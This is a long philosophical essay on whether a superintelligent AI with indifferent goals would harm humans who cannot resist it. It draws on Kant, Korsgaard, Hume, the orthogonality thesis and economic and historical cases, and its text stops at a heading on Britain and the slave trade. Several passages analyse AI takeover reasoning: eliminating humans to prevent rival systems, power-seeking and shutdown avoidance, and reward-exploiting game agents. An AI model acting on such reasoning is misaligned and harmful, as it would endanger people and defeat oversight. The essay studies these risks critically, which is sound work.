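*Instrumental Convergence*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people can endanger an AI system even if they are no match for it, contrary to what Barnett assumes. People who have built one superintelligence may be able to build another, which could compete with the first or destroy it. The first system would therefore have reason to stop them quickly, since it could not be sure how long they would take. A coalition of AI systems would have the same reason, because each newcomer would reduce the existing members' shares.

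This objection is strong because it applies even if people cannot hurt the system themselves. The islanders cannot hurt the settler, but he would have good reason to worry if one of them knew how to signal to a warship. He could stop her, though, by taking away her mirror. A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that an advanced AI society could assign several superintelligent police officers to every human being. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill people than to monitor them closely enough, since they would keep trying to get round the monitoring. If he is wrong, the fear of a rival gives the system a reason to take away people's computers, but not to kill them.

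*If Anyone Builds It* describes the problem as indifference, not malice. It predicts that a superintelligence would want many strange things, and that happy, free human beings would not be the best way to provide any of them. Having many goals also makes a system harder to satisfy. Even if more resources would not help with 999 of its goals, it would still want more if they helped with the last one.

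### Must an AI system want so much?

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether AI systems will have goals of this kind (an "x-risk", or existential risk, is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). She agrees that an agent which always maximises some quantity will often want to control everything. An agent that wants everything to be red and another that wants everything to be a cube could share a world of red cubes, but they would become rivals if there were not enough energy for both projects. However, this reasoning doesn't apply to goals that are easy to satisfy or concern only the near future. A system might also make a supermarket chain profitable without taking every opportunity to make it more so. Companies would have some reason to prefer such systems, because relentless ones would be hard to use safely.

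Yudkowsky thinks commercial pressure works the other way. If an AI system escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would regard it as a failure and build another. He adds that a lazy system might build a hard-working one to serve it, because that would be the least trouble. Both considerations seem real, and which matters more is an empirical question.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the argument conflates three claims: that power would help agents achieve their goals, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The third claim is much stronger than the first two. Thorstad could use more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

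He then examines a well-known attempt to prove that agents tend to seek power, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or enter a room from which it can reach either of two others. If we assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to these outcomes in every possible order, the best outcome is reachable from the room in four of the six orders. The theorem generalises this result: across the ways of shuffling an agent's values, options that keep more outcomes open tend to be better. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would gather resources at others' expense.

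Thorstad makes three objections:

- The theorem supports a claim about avoiding shutdown, and avoiding shutdown need not involve disempowering anyone. An agent that wants to save the whales would also like to keep its options open.
- Designers could replace the single shutdown state with a large "Dreamland" of harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which the agent can never leave. By the theorem, most agents would then tend to go to Dreamland. Either the danger is easy to fix, or counting states is a poor guide to what agents do.
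- Shuffled values say little about an actual agent. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her, and the many other crimes he could commit against her do not make him any more likely to commit one.

These are good objections to using the theorem as a forecast. They are weaker against Bostrom's informal argument, which relies on energy and materials being useful for so many projects. They also don't show that an indifferent agent would avoid harming others. Concern for other people keeps Thorstad out of the bank, and premise 3 is about agents that have no such concern. His paper is better read as a challenge to the view that AI systems will lack it. As evidence that they may not, he reports that the language model GPT-4o refused, on moral grounds, to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. This suggests that the model could recognise what was wrong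 with the plan, but a chat answer is weak evidence of what a system would do with real power.

### When an indifferent agent does harm

Turner has described a world in which an AI with the wrong goals would have no reason to hurt anyone. In this world, the universe has two halves that cannot affect each other, with people in one and the AI in the other. If the AI cares only about the effects of its actions, it gains nothing by seeking power over people, because nothing it does can reach them. It might still fill its own half with things that people consider worthless. Turner uses the example to show that the danger depends on the agent's surroundings as well as its goals.

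The settler and the islanders share an island, so he has to compare what he would lose by leaving them alone with what he would lose by removing them. Suppose that each year he could gain 2 units from using the ground under the gardens, and that he loses 1 unit by working around the islanders and another 1 to their occasional sabotage. He therefore loses 4 units a year by leaving them alone. If keeping them off the ground would use up only 3 units a year, he would do so. But if he already had all the ground he could use, he would lose only 2 units a year by leaving them alone, and he would let them stay.

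If he becomes ten times as capable, removing them takes 0.3 units, and working around them and repairing sabotage take 0.1 each. As Brennan-Marquez says, removing them and leaving them alone both now take less. If he has no use for the ground, he still leaves the islanders alone, which takes 0.2 units. But if the ground is worth even 0.2 units to him, he loses 0.4 by leaving them alone, so he removes them. Whether a very capable agent that does not care about the weak will harm them therefore depends largely on whether it has any further use for what they occupy.

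The table gives the main cases for an agent that needs no help from the weak and gives their welfare no weight.

| Can the agent's goals be satisfied? | Do the weak hold anything it wants? | Could they obstruct it or build a rival? | Which costs it less overall? | What happens to the weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, and it has enough | No | No | Avoiding them | It leaves them alone |
| Yes, and it has enough | No | Yes | Disarming and watching them | They live, but under guard |
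| Yes, and it has enough | No | Yes | Removing them | It removes them |
| No | Yes, within easy reach | Yes or no | Removing them | It removes them and uses what they had |
| No | Yes, but expensive to take | No | Avoiding them | They are safe until taking it becomes cheaper |
| No | No, as in Turner's divided universe | No | Avoiding them | It leaves them alone |
| Yes or no | No, but they live where its work does damage | No | Carrying on as before | It harms them without meaning to |

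Barnett is right about some of these cases, and they show that independence alone does not give an agent a reason to kill. But an AI system built on Earth would start out sharing the planet and its energy sources with people, so Turner's divided universe is a poor model of its situation. Even a system with modest goals would have to consider what people might build next, and it could safely ignore them only if they could no longer build a rival.

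## Does reason itself forbid harming the weak, whatever the agent wants?

An agent that gives no weight to the interests of the weak leaves them alone only while they are not in its way. Some philosophers think that even this agent has a reason to spare them, because consistency requires anyone who acts for reasons to respect others. If these philosophers are right, the settler who clears the gardens is reasoning badly as well as doing something most people deplore.

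### Kant's two formulas

The best-known arguments of this kind come from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). One is based on his Formula of Universal Law, under which agents must act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Applied to the settler, the argument is roughly as follows.

1. Anyone who acts for a reason acts on a maxim, a principle about what to do, in what circumstances and for what purpose. The settler's maxim is to take whatever he can use from people who cannot stop him.
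2. If those circumstances and that purpose justify him, they would justify anyone else in the same position.
3. So he can rationally act on the maxim only if he can will that everyone act on it.
4. He cannot will this, because he might one day be the person who cannot stop someone else.
5. So he has a reason not to act on the maxim, whatever he wants.

Kant thought that some maxims could not exist as universal practices. If everyone made false promises to borrow money, nobody would lend on a promise. He thought that other maxims, such as never helping anyone, could be universal practices, but that no rational person could choose a world in which they were. Robbing the weak seems to belong to this second group, since a world in which the strong rob the weak is easy to imagine. The argument therefore depends on step 4.

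Henry Sidgwick attacked this kind of step in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He thought a strong man might weigh the chances of life and prefer a world without benevolence, because he expected to give more help than he would receive. Sharadin describes a common interpretation on which Kant's argument for helping others assumes agents with limited bodies and minds, who will sometimes need help themselves. An agent that was sure it would never be weak could will that the strong take what they like. On this reading, the formula protects the islanders only while the settler might end up in their position, so the argument depends on mutual vulnerability again. A Kantian can reply that the settler should choose as a rational being and not as a man with guns. But the settler would need a reason to disregard his guns, and the formula was supposed to provide that reason.

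Kant's Formula of Humanity does not depend on who might need help. It tells us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Korsgaard and Allen Wood have reconstructed the argument behind it along these lines:

1. A rational agent regards the ends he pursues as worth pursuing.
2. Those ends have worth only because someone has chosen them.
3. If his choosing gives them worth, he must regard himself, as the one who chooses, as having worth that does not depend on any further end.
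4. Every other rational being has the same ground for regarding itself this way.
5. So he must treat every rational being as an end.

The formula condemns a settler who wants the islanders gone because he fails to treat them as ends, even though he isn't using them as a means to anything. Critics object to the move from step 4 to step 5. The settler can accept that each islander has the same ground for valuing herself as he has for valuing himself, but it seems to follow only that everyone should value himself. Some also reject step 2, since people often choose things, such as relief from pain, because those things already seem worth having.

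### Korsgaard on valuing one's own humanity

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard tried to close the gap between self and others.

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons.
2. They find reasons in their practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as parent, explorer or citizen.
3. Someone can give up almost any particular identity, but he could not act without having some identity or other.
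4. He needs one because he is human, which for Korsgaard means a being that needs reasons in order to act. If he treats any of his identities as a source of reasons, he must therefore value his own humanity.
5. Reasons are public. A reason that arises from one person's humanity has force for anyone who can understand it.
6. So he must value the humanity of everyone.

Critics mostly attack step 5. Korsgaard defended it by comparing reasons with language, which Ludwig Wittgenstein had argued could not be private. If a victim asks her tormentor how he would like to be treated that way, he cannot hear her words as mere noise. Korsgaard thought that by understanding them he acknowledges that her objection gives him a reason to stop. But a chess player can understand why her opponent wants to take her queen without having any reason to let him. The settler might understand the islanders' reasons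 in the same way.

Step 4 is also open to question. Sharadin describes Korsgaard as holding that all rational agents have an instrumental reason to value their own capacity for having goals, whatever those goals are. If the reason is only instrumental, the settler can value his own capacity because he needs it to achieve anything, and that need doesn't commit him to respecting the same capacity in anyone else.

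In her later book *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard argued that a person has to govern herself by universal principles in order to be a single agent rather than a collection of impulses. *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism* (Cummiskey 2011) praises her account of why morality is rationally necessary and concentrates on her reason for rejecting theories that judge acts by their results. Even if she is right that morality is rationally necessary, this dispute matters to the weak, because an agent that valued everyone's humanity but cared only about results might sacrifice a few hundred islanders to save more people elsewhere.

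Kant held that we have duties only to rational beings, and so none to animals. Korsgaard argued in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) that we have duties to animals too.

1. When we pursue what is good for us, we treat it as good absolutely, meaning that everyone has reason to respect it.
2. In doing so, we claim to be ends in ourselves.
3. Much of what we claim this for, such as food, comfort and freedom from pain, is good for us because we are creatures for whom things can go well or badly, and not because we are rational.
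4. Animals are creatures of this kind too.
5. So we must treat animals as ends in themselves, although they cannot make or obey moral laws.

This argument would protect beings that cannot bargain, promise or retaliate, which Hume thought had only our compassion to protect them. Critics can attack step 1, because an agent may pursue its own good without thinking that anyone else should respect that good. They can also deny that the claim in step 2 rests on being a creature rather than on being rational. Since the argument starts from an agent's concern for its own good, it may not apply to a machine for which nothing is good or bad.

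### Gewirth on what every agent needs

Alan Gewirth's argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) starts from what an agent needs in order to act. He states it in the first person to show what any agent must accept from its own point of view.

1. I act for purposes that I consider good enough to pursue.
2. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and a basic level of well-being to achieve them.
3. So I must have freedom and well-being.
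4. So others must not take them from me, which means that I have a right to them.
5. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes.
6. So every agent with purposes has the same right, and I must respect it.

Most of the criticism concerns the move from "I must have this" in step 3 to "others must respect it" in step 4. Gewirth argued that an agent who refuses to make this move contradicts himself. If the agent denies that others must leave his freedom alone, he accepts that they may take it away, and so accepts that he may be without something he has just said he must have.

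Bernard Williams replied, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), that the agent need not make any rule for other people, and can decline to say that they must not interfere with him without saying that they may. A boxer, for example, must stay on his feet to win, and he tries to, but he doesn't think his opponent has a duty not to knock him down.

This reply seems good, and it applies especially well to powerful agents. The settler needs his freedom and safety as much as anyone does, but he can secure them with his rifle and doesn't need to ask the islanders to respect them. The later steps of Gewirth's argument are easier to defend, because if the settler did claim a right on the basis of being an agent, he could hardly deny it to other agents. But Gewirth first has to show that the settler must claim a right at all.

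### Suffering as a reason in itself

Moral realists, who believe in moral truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes, can avoid this difficulty. They can hold that the islanders' suffering is a reason not to cause it, and that someone who fails to see this is missing a fact. They therefore do not have to show that the settler's concern for himself commits him to concern for others.

Derek Parfit defended such a view in *On What Matters* (2011). He thought that our reasons come from facts about the things we might want or do, not from our wanting them. On his view, everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, even someone with no desire to avoid it. Bostrom quotes an earlier example of Parfit's, a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference", who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way except when they will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose great suffering next Tuesday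 over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considered this preference irrational. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* similarly claims that a fully rational person would recognise that the day of the week doesn't affect how bad a pain is.

In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer go further and argue that whose pain it is makes no more difference than the day of the week on which it occurs. They take from Sidgwick the principle that, from an impartial point of view, one individual's good matters no more than another's, and they think reason can grasp this directly. They also answer the objection that evolution produced our moral beliefs. Natural selection easily explains why people favour themselves and their relatives, which is a reason to distrust that preference. But it does not easily explain the belief that a stranger's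 good matters equally, so they think this belief is more likely to come from reason.

Parfit was more cautious about how strong this reason is. He thought people often have sufficient reason to do what is better for themselves even if something else would be better overall. But several hundred lives would surely outweigh a convenient piece of ground.

According to realism, the powerful have a normative reason not to harm the weak, even if the weak have no leverage over them. But a realist has little to offer someone who does not see this supposed truth. The settler has not contradicted himself, and the realist can only ask him to reconsider.

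### The Humean reply

Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the opening section of the third book of his *Treatise*, argued that morality cannot be a discovery of reason alone. His main argument is short:

1. Moral beliefs influence what people do.
2. Reason alone never influences what people do.
3. So the rules of morality are not conclusions of reason.

Hume supports step 2 by arguing that reason discovers truth and falsehood, whereas passions and actions cannot be true or false. Reason can affect conduct only by helping us discover that something we would want exists, or how to get it. A man makes a mistake of fact if he thinks a disgusting fruit is delicious or picks the wrong way to reach it, but wanting it is not a further mistake. By this standard, the settler would be mistaken if the flat ground turned out to be a swamp, but not merely for preferring it to the islanders'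 lives.

Hume argued against philosophers who thought that right and wrong consist in eternal relations that bind every rational mind, including God's. He objected that if they were correct, the same relation would have to be wrong wherever it appeared. Suppose an oak drops an acorn, and the young tree grows until it overshadows and kills its parent. The relation between the trees is the same as in parricide, but nobody thinks the young tree has done wrong. Many readers will answer that a tree has no will. Hume responded that the will is only a different cause of the same relation, but this will not satisfy anyone who thinks that morality is about what agents choose.

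Hume also made an argument that does not depend on the trees. He wrote, "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." A philosopher who had proved that the relations exist would therefore still have to prove that knowing them moves every rational mind, however much those minds differ. Hume thought nobody could prove this without experience, because we learn what causes what only by observation, and we should not extend what we learn to cases we have not observed.

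Korsgaard answered part of this in a 1986 paper, *Skepticism about Practical Reason*. She argued that reasons must be able to move people insofar as they are rational, but that people can fail to be rational through rage, grief or depression. So the fact that the settler feels nothing does not show that he has no reason. This is a fair point about normative reasons, but it also means that they cannot guarantee good behaviour, since an agent can have such reasons and still act against them.

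Williams gave the Humean view its most influential modern form in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). He argued that someone has a reason to do something only if he could become motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from the motives he already has. Those motives include loyalties, projects and habits of evaluation as well as desires. Sound deliberation corrects errors of fact, so a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to mix the contents of his "gin" bottle with tonic and drink it if the bottle contains petrol. Deliberation can also use imagination, so a settler who would be horrified if he pictured the massacre vividly already has a reason not to carry it out. If none of his motives would lead him to refrain even then, Williams would deny that he has such a reason.

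Williams thought we could still call a man who treats others badly cruel or brutal, and wish that he were different, but could not truthfully add that he has a reason to change. Manne (2011), in *Not by Reasons Alone*, also defends the view that reasons depend on desires, and argues that practical reason should not be the master concept in ethics. On such a view, the settler's conduct can be as bad as anyone thinks it is, even if he has reasoned perfectly.

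### The coherent Caligula

In 1999, Allan Gibbard tested Korsgaard's argument by imagining a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. This Caligula has his facts right, reasons well and has thought hard about his aims, which are consistent. Gibbard could find no error of logic in him. He thinks we can still condemn Caligula, but that in doing so we express our own view of how to live, including how to live if we were in Caligula's position.

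Sharon Street discusses the example in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She holds that reasons depend on an agent's own evaluative attitudes, so she accepts that a fully coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people, though the rest of us would have every reason to stop him. She also doubts that our reactions to such characters are good evidence, because real people are never so single-minded and we struggle to imagine anyone who is. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports her observation that one version of Parfit's man, whose preferences change at midnight, is in conflict with himself, because on Monday he arranges the agony that he will regret on Tuesday. That conflict, which Caligula does not have, may be part of why the man seems irrational.

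A realist can answer that Caligula may be wrong about what matters even if his values are coherent, just as a conspiracy theorist may have perfectly consistent beliefs and still be wrong about the world. Korsgaard can say that he makes a mistake by valuing only his own humanity. So the example does not settle whether he has a normative reason to stop. But none of the replies shows that he would stop, and people who share a world with a powerful agent need to know how it will behave.

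### Can a superintelligent system want anything at all?

The corresponding claim about AI is the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows some exceptions. For example, a very stupid system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and a highly intelligent system with an urgent goal of becoming stupid might soon lose its intelligence.

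Bostrom argued that the thesis can be true even if Hume is wrong about motivation. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a system might have other desires strong enough to outweigh that motivation, or might be very intelligent without forming those beliefs. He also took no side on whether Parfit's man is irrational. The man could plan superbly while lacking whatever sensitivity to reasons full rationality requires. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, a system could plan superbly without being able to understand them.

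Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people slide from this claim to the much stronger one that hostile AI is likely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the complete separation of intelligence from values as highly unrealistic, and traces that idea to classical decision theory, which assumes that what an agent knows is independent of what it values. If intelligence and values usually develop together, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser might be possible but improbable, and Bostrom's thesis would still stand but be much less alarming.

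Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who appeal to the orthogonality thesis to show that AI threatens humanity use "intelligence" in two senses. A system would need general intelligence, an improved version of the abilities people have, to escape human control. But the thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to serve a given goal. People can also reflect on their goals and change them, so a system that surpassed people in every respect should be able to do so too.

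Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may realise that losing one battle would help to win the war. They argue that a dangerous AI system would have to think like the general. Their example is a vastly improved Go program that works out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. They ask why a program that can see so far beyond the board could not also see that some things matter more than winning at Go. They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument of this form for existential risk, although they accept that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage.

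The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligent system could reflect on its goals, but argues that it would need a standard for comparing them. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and would usually keep the one it had. It might change if a stronger system threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it switched, and offered a mountain of them if it did, because switching would then lead to more paperclips.

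Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes it harder, for example, to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means only "leads to more wins at Go", then "keeping a promise is better, other things being equal" is false, and a clever Go program will reject it. This reply assumes that "better" has no meaning independent of the program's goals, which a realist denies. Häggström admits that his defence of stable goals is partly circular if realism of the right kind is true.

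### Knowing, judging and acting

For a moral truth to protect the weak from a superintelligent system, the truth has to exist and the system has to know it. The system also has to accept it as an answer to the question of what to do, not just as a fact about what people call morality. Finally, that judgment has to motivate the system strongly enough to outweigh its other goals.

Häggström calls a similar combination of claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The claims are that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that learning them necessarily leads to acting on them. He doubts that all three are true, but thinks we should give the combination some probability. He also describes intermediate possibilities, in which reflection might lead systems to one of several stable goals. Designers would then need to start a system near a good one.

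Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that a system could answer moral questions better than any person, and even write excellent ethics papers, without caring whether it does what it ought to do. Moral reasoning is an ability, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about goals. A system whose only final goal is to make paperclips will normally have no motive to exchange that goal for a better one.

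People do change their final goals. But Dung suggests that the right comparison for an AI's final goals may be basic drives, such as the need for food and oxygen, which people don't reason themselves out of. He adds that AI systems may differ from people in this respect. Developers can reward a system for almost any result during training, and it may become very good at obtaining the reward even if the result is pointless. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles endlessly because this earned points. Dung leaves open whether training with just any reward could produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need.

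The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. Dung replies that Railton's argument is about moral abilities, not motives. Dung is right if responding to a moral consideration only means recognising it. But if it also means being motivated by it, Railton's argument gives a reason to expect many intelligent systems to be at least somewhat moral, though it doesn't prove that all will be.

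Some philosophers hope to connect moral judgment with action through moral internalism. In a strong version, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must have some motivation to do it. Dung reports that in a large 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. We cannot multiply these figures to find how many accept both, because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists hold weaker versions, in which such judgments motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational.

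Dung argues that even strong internalism would not make a superintelligence moral, because it is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. Suppose a system tells us that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. A strong internalist would accept that this could happen, but would deny that the system had sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

*Against Coercion* (2026) faces the same difficulty. It claims that if moral realism is true and an AI system is a genuine moral agent, the system will align with objective values whatever its designers want. If being a genuine moral agent includes being moved by moral reasons, as it presumably does, the claim holds, but we would still have to find out whether a given system is such an agent.

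The table shows where the chain from moral truth to action can break for a capable agent with harmful goals.

| Position | Where the chain breaks |
|---|---|
| Hume | At the truth itself, since reason alone discovers no moral truth that could move the agent |
| Williams | At the truth about the agent's reasons, if sound deliberation from its motives would not lead it to spare the weak |
| Parfit, de Lazari-Radek and Singer | Possibly between knowing and acting, since an agent can recognise a reason and ignore it |
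| Korsgaard and Gewirth | Nowhere if the agent is fully rational, but anywhere if it is merely clever |
| Bostrom | Anywhere, since skill at planning guarantees neither moral understanding nor moral motives |
| Dung | Between knowing and judging if strong internalism is true, and otherwise possibly between judging and acting |
| Müller and Cannon | At no obvious point, since a system with general intelligence should be able to revise its goals |

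Müller and Cannon anticipated the objection that a system might have moral insight without moral motivation. They replied that anyone who relies on this possibility must argue for it, and would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. That is a reasonable demand on someone who claims that a superintelligence would be dangerous. But someone who claims that it would be safe because it is intelligent needs an argument that it would have moral motivation, and neither realism nor intelligence alone provides one.

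Even if the chain holds, the outcome could be bad for people. Häggström discusses Bostrom's example of a world in which the true morality requires as much pleasure as possible. A system that acted on this morality might replace human bodies with matter arranged to feel more pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested that the system could convert almost all of the accessible universe and leave the Milky Way to us, but a perfectly moral system might refuse this compromise.

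### What any agent has reason to do

A superintelligent system might want anything, but we could still know some of what it would have instrumental reason to do if some acts served almost any goal. Several philosophers have looked for such acts, hoping to find morally good ones. Mark Schroeder, as Sharadin explains, accepts the Humean view that all practical reasons come from an agent's desires. But he points out that moral reasons could still apply to everyone if some acts promoted everyone's desires, whatever those were. Bostrom used the same kind of reasoning to reach the opposite result, that almost any superintelligent agent would have reason to acquire enormous resources.

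Sharadin objects that whether an act promotes a goal depends on what we compare the act with. He imagines an academic who wants tenure and has a 95 per cent chance of getting it if he publishes regularly, 75 per cent if he publishes occasionally, and 0.1 per cent if he never publishes. Publishing occasionally promotes his goal compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. So an instrumental reason is always a reason to do one thing rather than another. Almost whatever a man called Brett wants, he has a reason to eat people rather than poison, but this puts his neighbours at risk only if those are his only options.

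Similarly, almost any agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none, but this is not dangerous if it can easily acquire a moderate amount. A reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be dangerous, but Sharadin thinks many goals do not give an agent that reason. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million, and someone who wants to be middle class would fail if he became too rich.

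Sharadin reaches a similar conclusion on another account of promotion, where an act promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. If an agent wants to count grains of sand, each grain she counts brings the world closer to her goal, but extra money by itself does not. He also points out that even for open-ended goals, such as calculating more digits of pi, having extreme resources may help, but trying to get them is difficult and risky.

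That last reply gets weaker as the agent gets stronger, because taking resources from people who cannot resist involves little risk. The comparison with gum also holds only if the agent is content with its chance of success. Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps checking that it has made 32 paperclips, and extra resources might slightly raise even a high chance that it has. But Sharadin is right that we cannot work out how dangerous an agent is without knowing something about its goals and its alternatives.

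The same point counts against the claim that every agent has an instrumental reason to spare the weak. If the settler wanted only a stick of gum from his own stores, he would have no instrumental reason to kill the islanders or to save them.

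## How have people and language models treated those who cannot retaliate?

Since the 1980s, economists have tested, on a small scale, how people treat someone they neither need nor fear. In the dictator game, one person (the dictator) receives some money and decides how much of it to give to a stranger, who has no say. Neither usually learns who the other is, so the stranger cannot reward or punish the dictator later.

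Most people give away some of the money in a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum and the other has no say. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, combined the results of more than a hundred experiments and found that dictators gave away about 28 per cent on average. More than a third gave nothing, and about one in six split the money equally.

### When dictators can also take

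Dictators might give because they care about the stranger, or because they don't want to look mean. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, tried to separate these motives by changing what dictators could do. He gave two students $5 each, and gave one of them, the dictator, another $5. In the ordinary version, the dictator could pass on any part of the extra $5. In other versions, she could also take some of the stranger's money. Each student played only one version.

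| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave anything | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, after both had worked for their money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

If the dictators in the first version gave because they wanted the stranger to have more, the option of taking $1 should not have stopped them, since they could still give just as much. List tentatively suggests that the options change what people expect of a decent person. Keeping the extra $5 is the most selfish choice in the ordinary game, but it looks moderate if the dictator could also have taken money from the stranger. Nicholas Bardsley had already found a similar effect in a game where dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two. Engel's analysis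 found no significant effect of this kind, but Zhang and Ortmann rechecked it in 2014, questioned how he had coded the taking experiments, and found that the option to take does reduce giving.

A 2006 experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues shows how much appearances can matter. Dictators, who were dividing $10 with a stranger, could instead leave with $9, and the stranger would get nothing and never learn of the game. About a third left. Someone who cared only about money would have stayed and kept all $10, and someone who wanted to help could have stayed, kept $9 and given the stranger $1. Almost nobody paid to leave when the stranger would not have learned of the game anyway.

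These experiments give more reason to expect people to refrain from robbery than to expect them to be generous. When List's dictators could take up to $5 of money that nobody had worked for, at least half of them took $4.50 or more. But when both students had first spent half an hour sorting mail for a charity, 31 of the 47 dictators neither gave nor took anything, and only 13 took. The version with earned money is closest to the settler example, because the islanders need the settler to leave gardens that they planted themselves, not to give them presents. In later experiments that kept the possible final amounts the same, strangers ended up with more when a dictator had to take money to reach the selfish result than when she only had to withhold it. Many people evidently have some scruple about taking that does not depend on what the victim can do to them.

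It is less clear how far this scruple extends, because the dictators in List's experiment were students at one university, could gain only $5, and knew that researchers would see what they did.

### Horses after the tractor

Historical cases involve higher stakes than laboratory experiments but lack their controls. American horses never had bargaining power over their owners, but for a long time their owners needed them. The United States had nearly 26 million horses and mules in 1920. By 1958, after tractors, cars and lorries had taken over their work, it had fewer than 3.4 million, a fall of about 87 per cent.

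Much of the decline happened because owners stopped breeding horses. *Decline of Horses*, a newspaper report from the mid-1920s, gives figures suggesting that about half as many foals were born in 1924 as in 1918. It also reports that 43 per cent of farm horses were at least ten years old and only 11 per cent were under four. Owners also sent many horses to be slaughtered for meat. The slaughter counts as harm in a way that the reduced breeding does not, because a foal that was never conceived has no life to lose.

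Horses were expensive to keep because they needed land. *Reshaping the Landscape*, a history of the tractor, puts the cropland that fed American horses and mules at about 93 million acres at its peak in 1915. A farmer who bought a tractor could grow crops to sell on the land that had fed his horses. Like the settler whose machines could work the gardens without the islanders, he no longer needed his horses, and he could decide against keeping them without disliking them.

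The number of horses later recovered. Kilby (2007), in *The demographics of the U.S. equine population*, estimates it at about ten million and says it had risen for decades, although her count may not cover the same animals as the earlier ones. Most of these horses no longer pull ploughs, and people keep them for riding, sport and company. So affection and enjoyment can support a large population after its labour has lost its value, but the number of horses and how they live now depend on what their owners happen to enjoy. Kilby wonders whether rising land prices will make riding a hobby for the rich.

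Unlike horses, people decide for themselves whether to have children, so a powerful agent could not reduce their numbers just by losing interest in breeding them. But people can also object, organise and build machines, which might give the agent a reason to control them that farmers never had with horses.

### States that live on oil

A government that sells oil needs less from its people than one that relies on taxes. Olson's stationary bandit looks after his subjects because he takes a share of what they produce, and oil revenue weakens that motive. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit and coauthors, whom Mohseni cites, argue more generally that states have served people partly because states relied on their labour and thought.

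Michael Ross tested part of this idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He found that countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and several other differences. He suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces, and that growth from oil does less than other growth to bring about the social changes that usually favour democracy.

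Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). A comparison between countries can mislead if oil states would have been undemocratic anyway, as the Gulf monarchies might have been. Haber and Menaldo therefore tracked each country over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, to see whether it became less democratic as it relied more on oil, gas and minerals. They found no such tendency, and in some of their estimates greater reliance was associated with more democracy. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harmful effect appeared only from the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began to keep much more of the money.

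The dispute over oil states is about democracy, or how much say people have in government, rather than how well rulers treat them. Several Gulf states have given citizens free health care and secure jobs while collecting little or no income tax. But their rulers could still lose power in a revolt, so they had reason to keep citizens content even if they did not need their taxes. The same states have relied heavily on migrant workers, who have had few rights because employers could easily replace any one of them. Oil states are therefore a weak test of how rulers treat people they neither need nor fear. At most, they suggest that people lose political influence when a government stops needing their money, though this too is in doubt.

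### Britain and the slave trade

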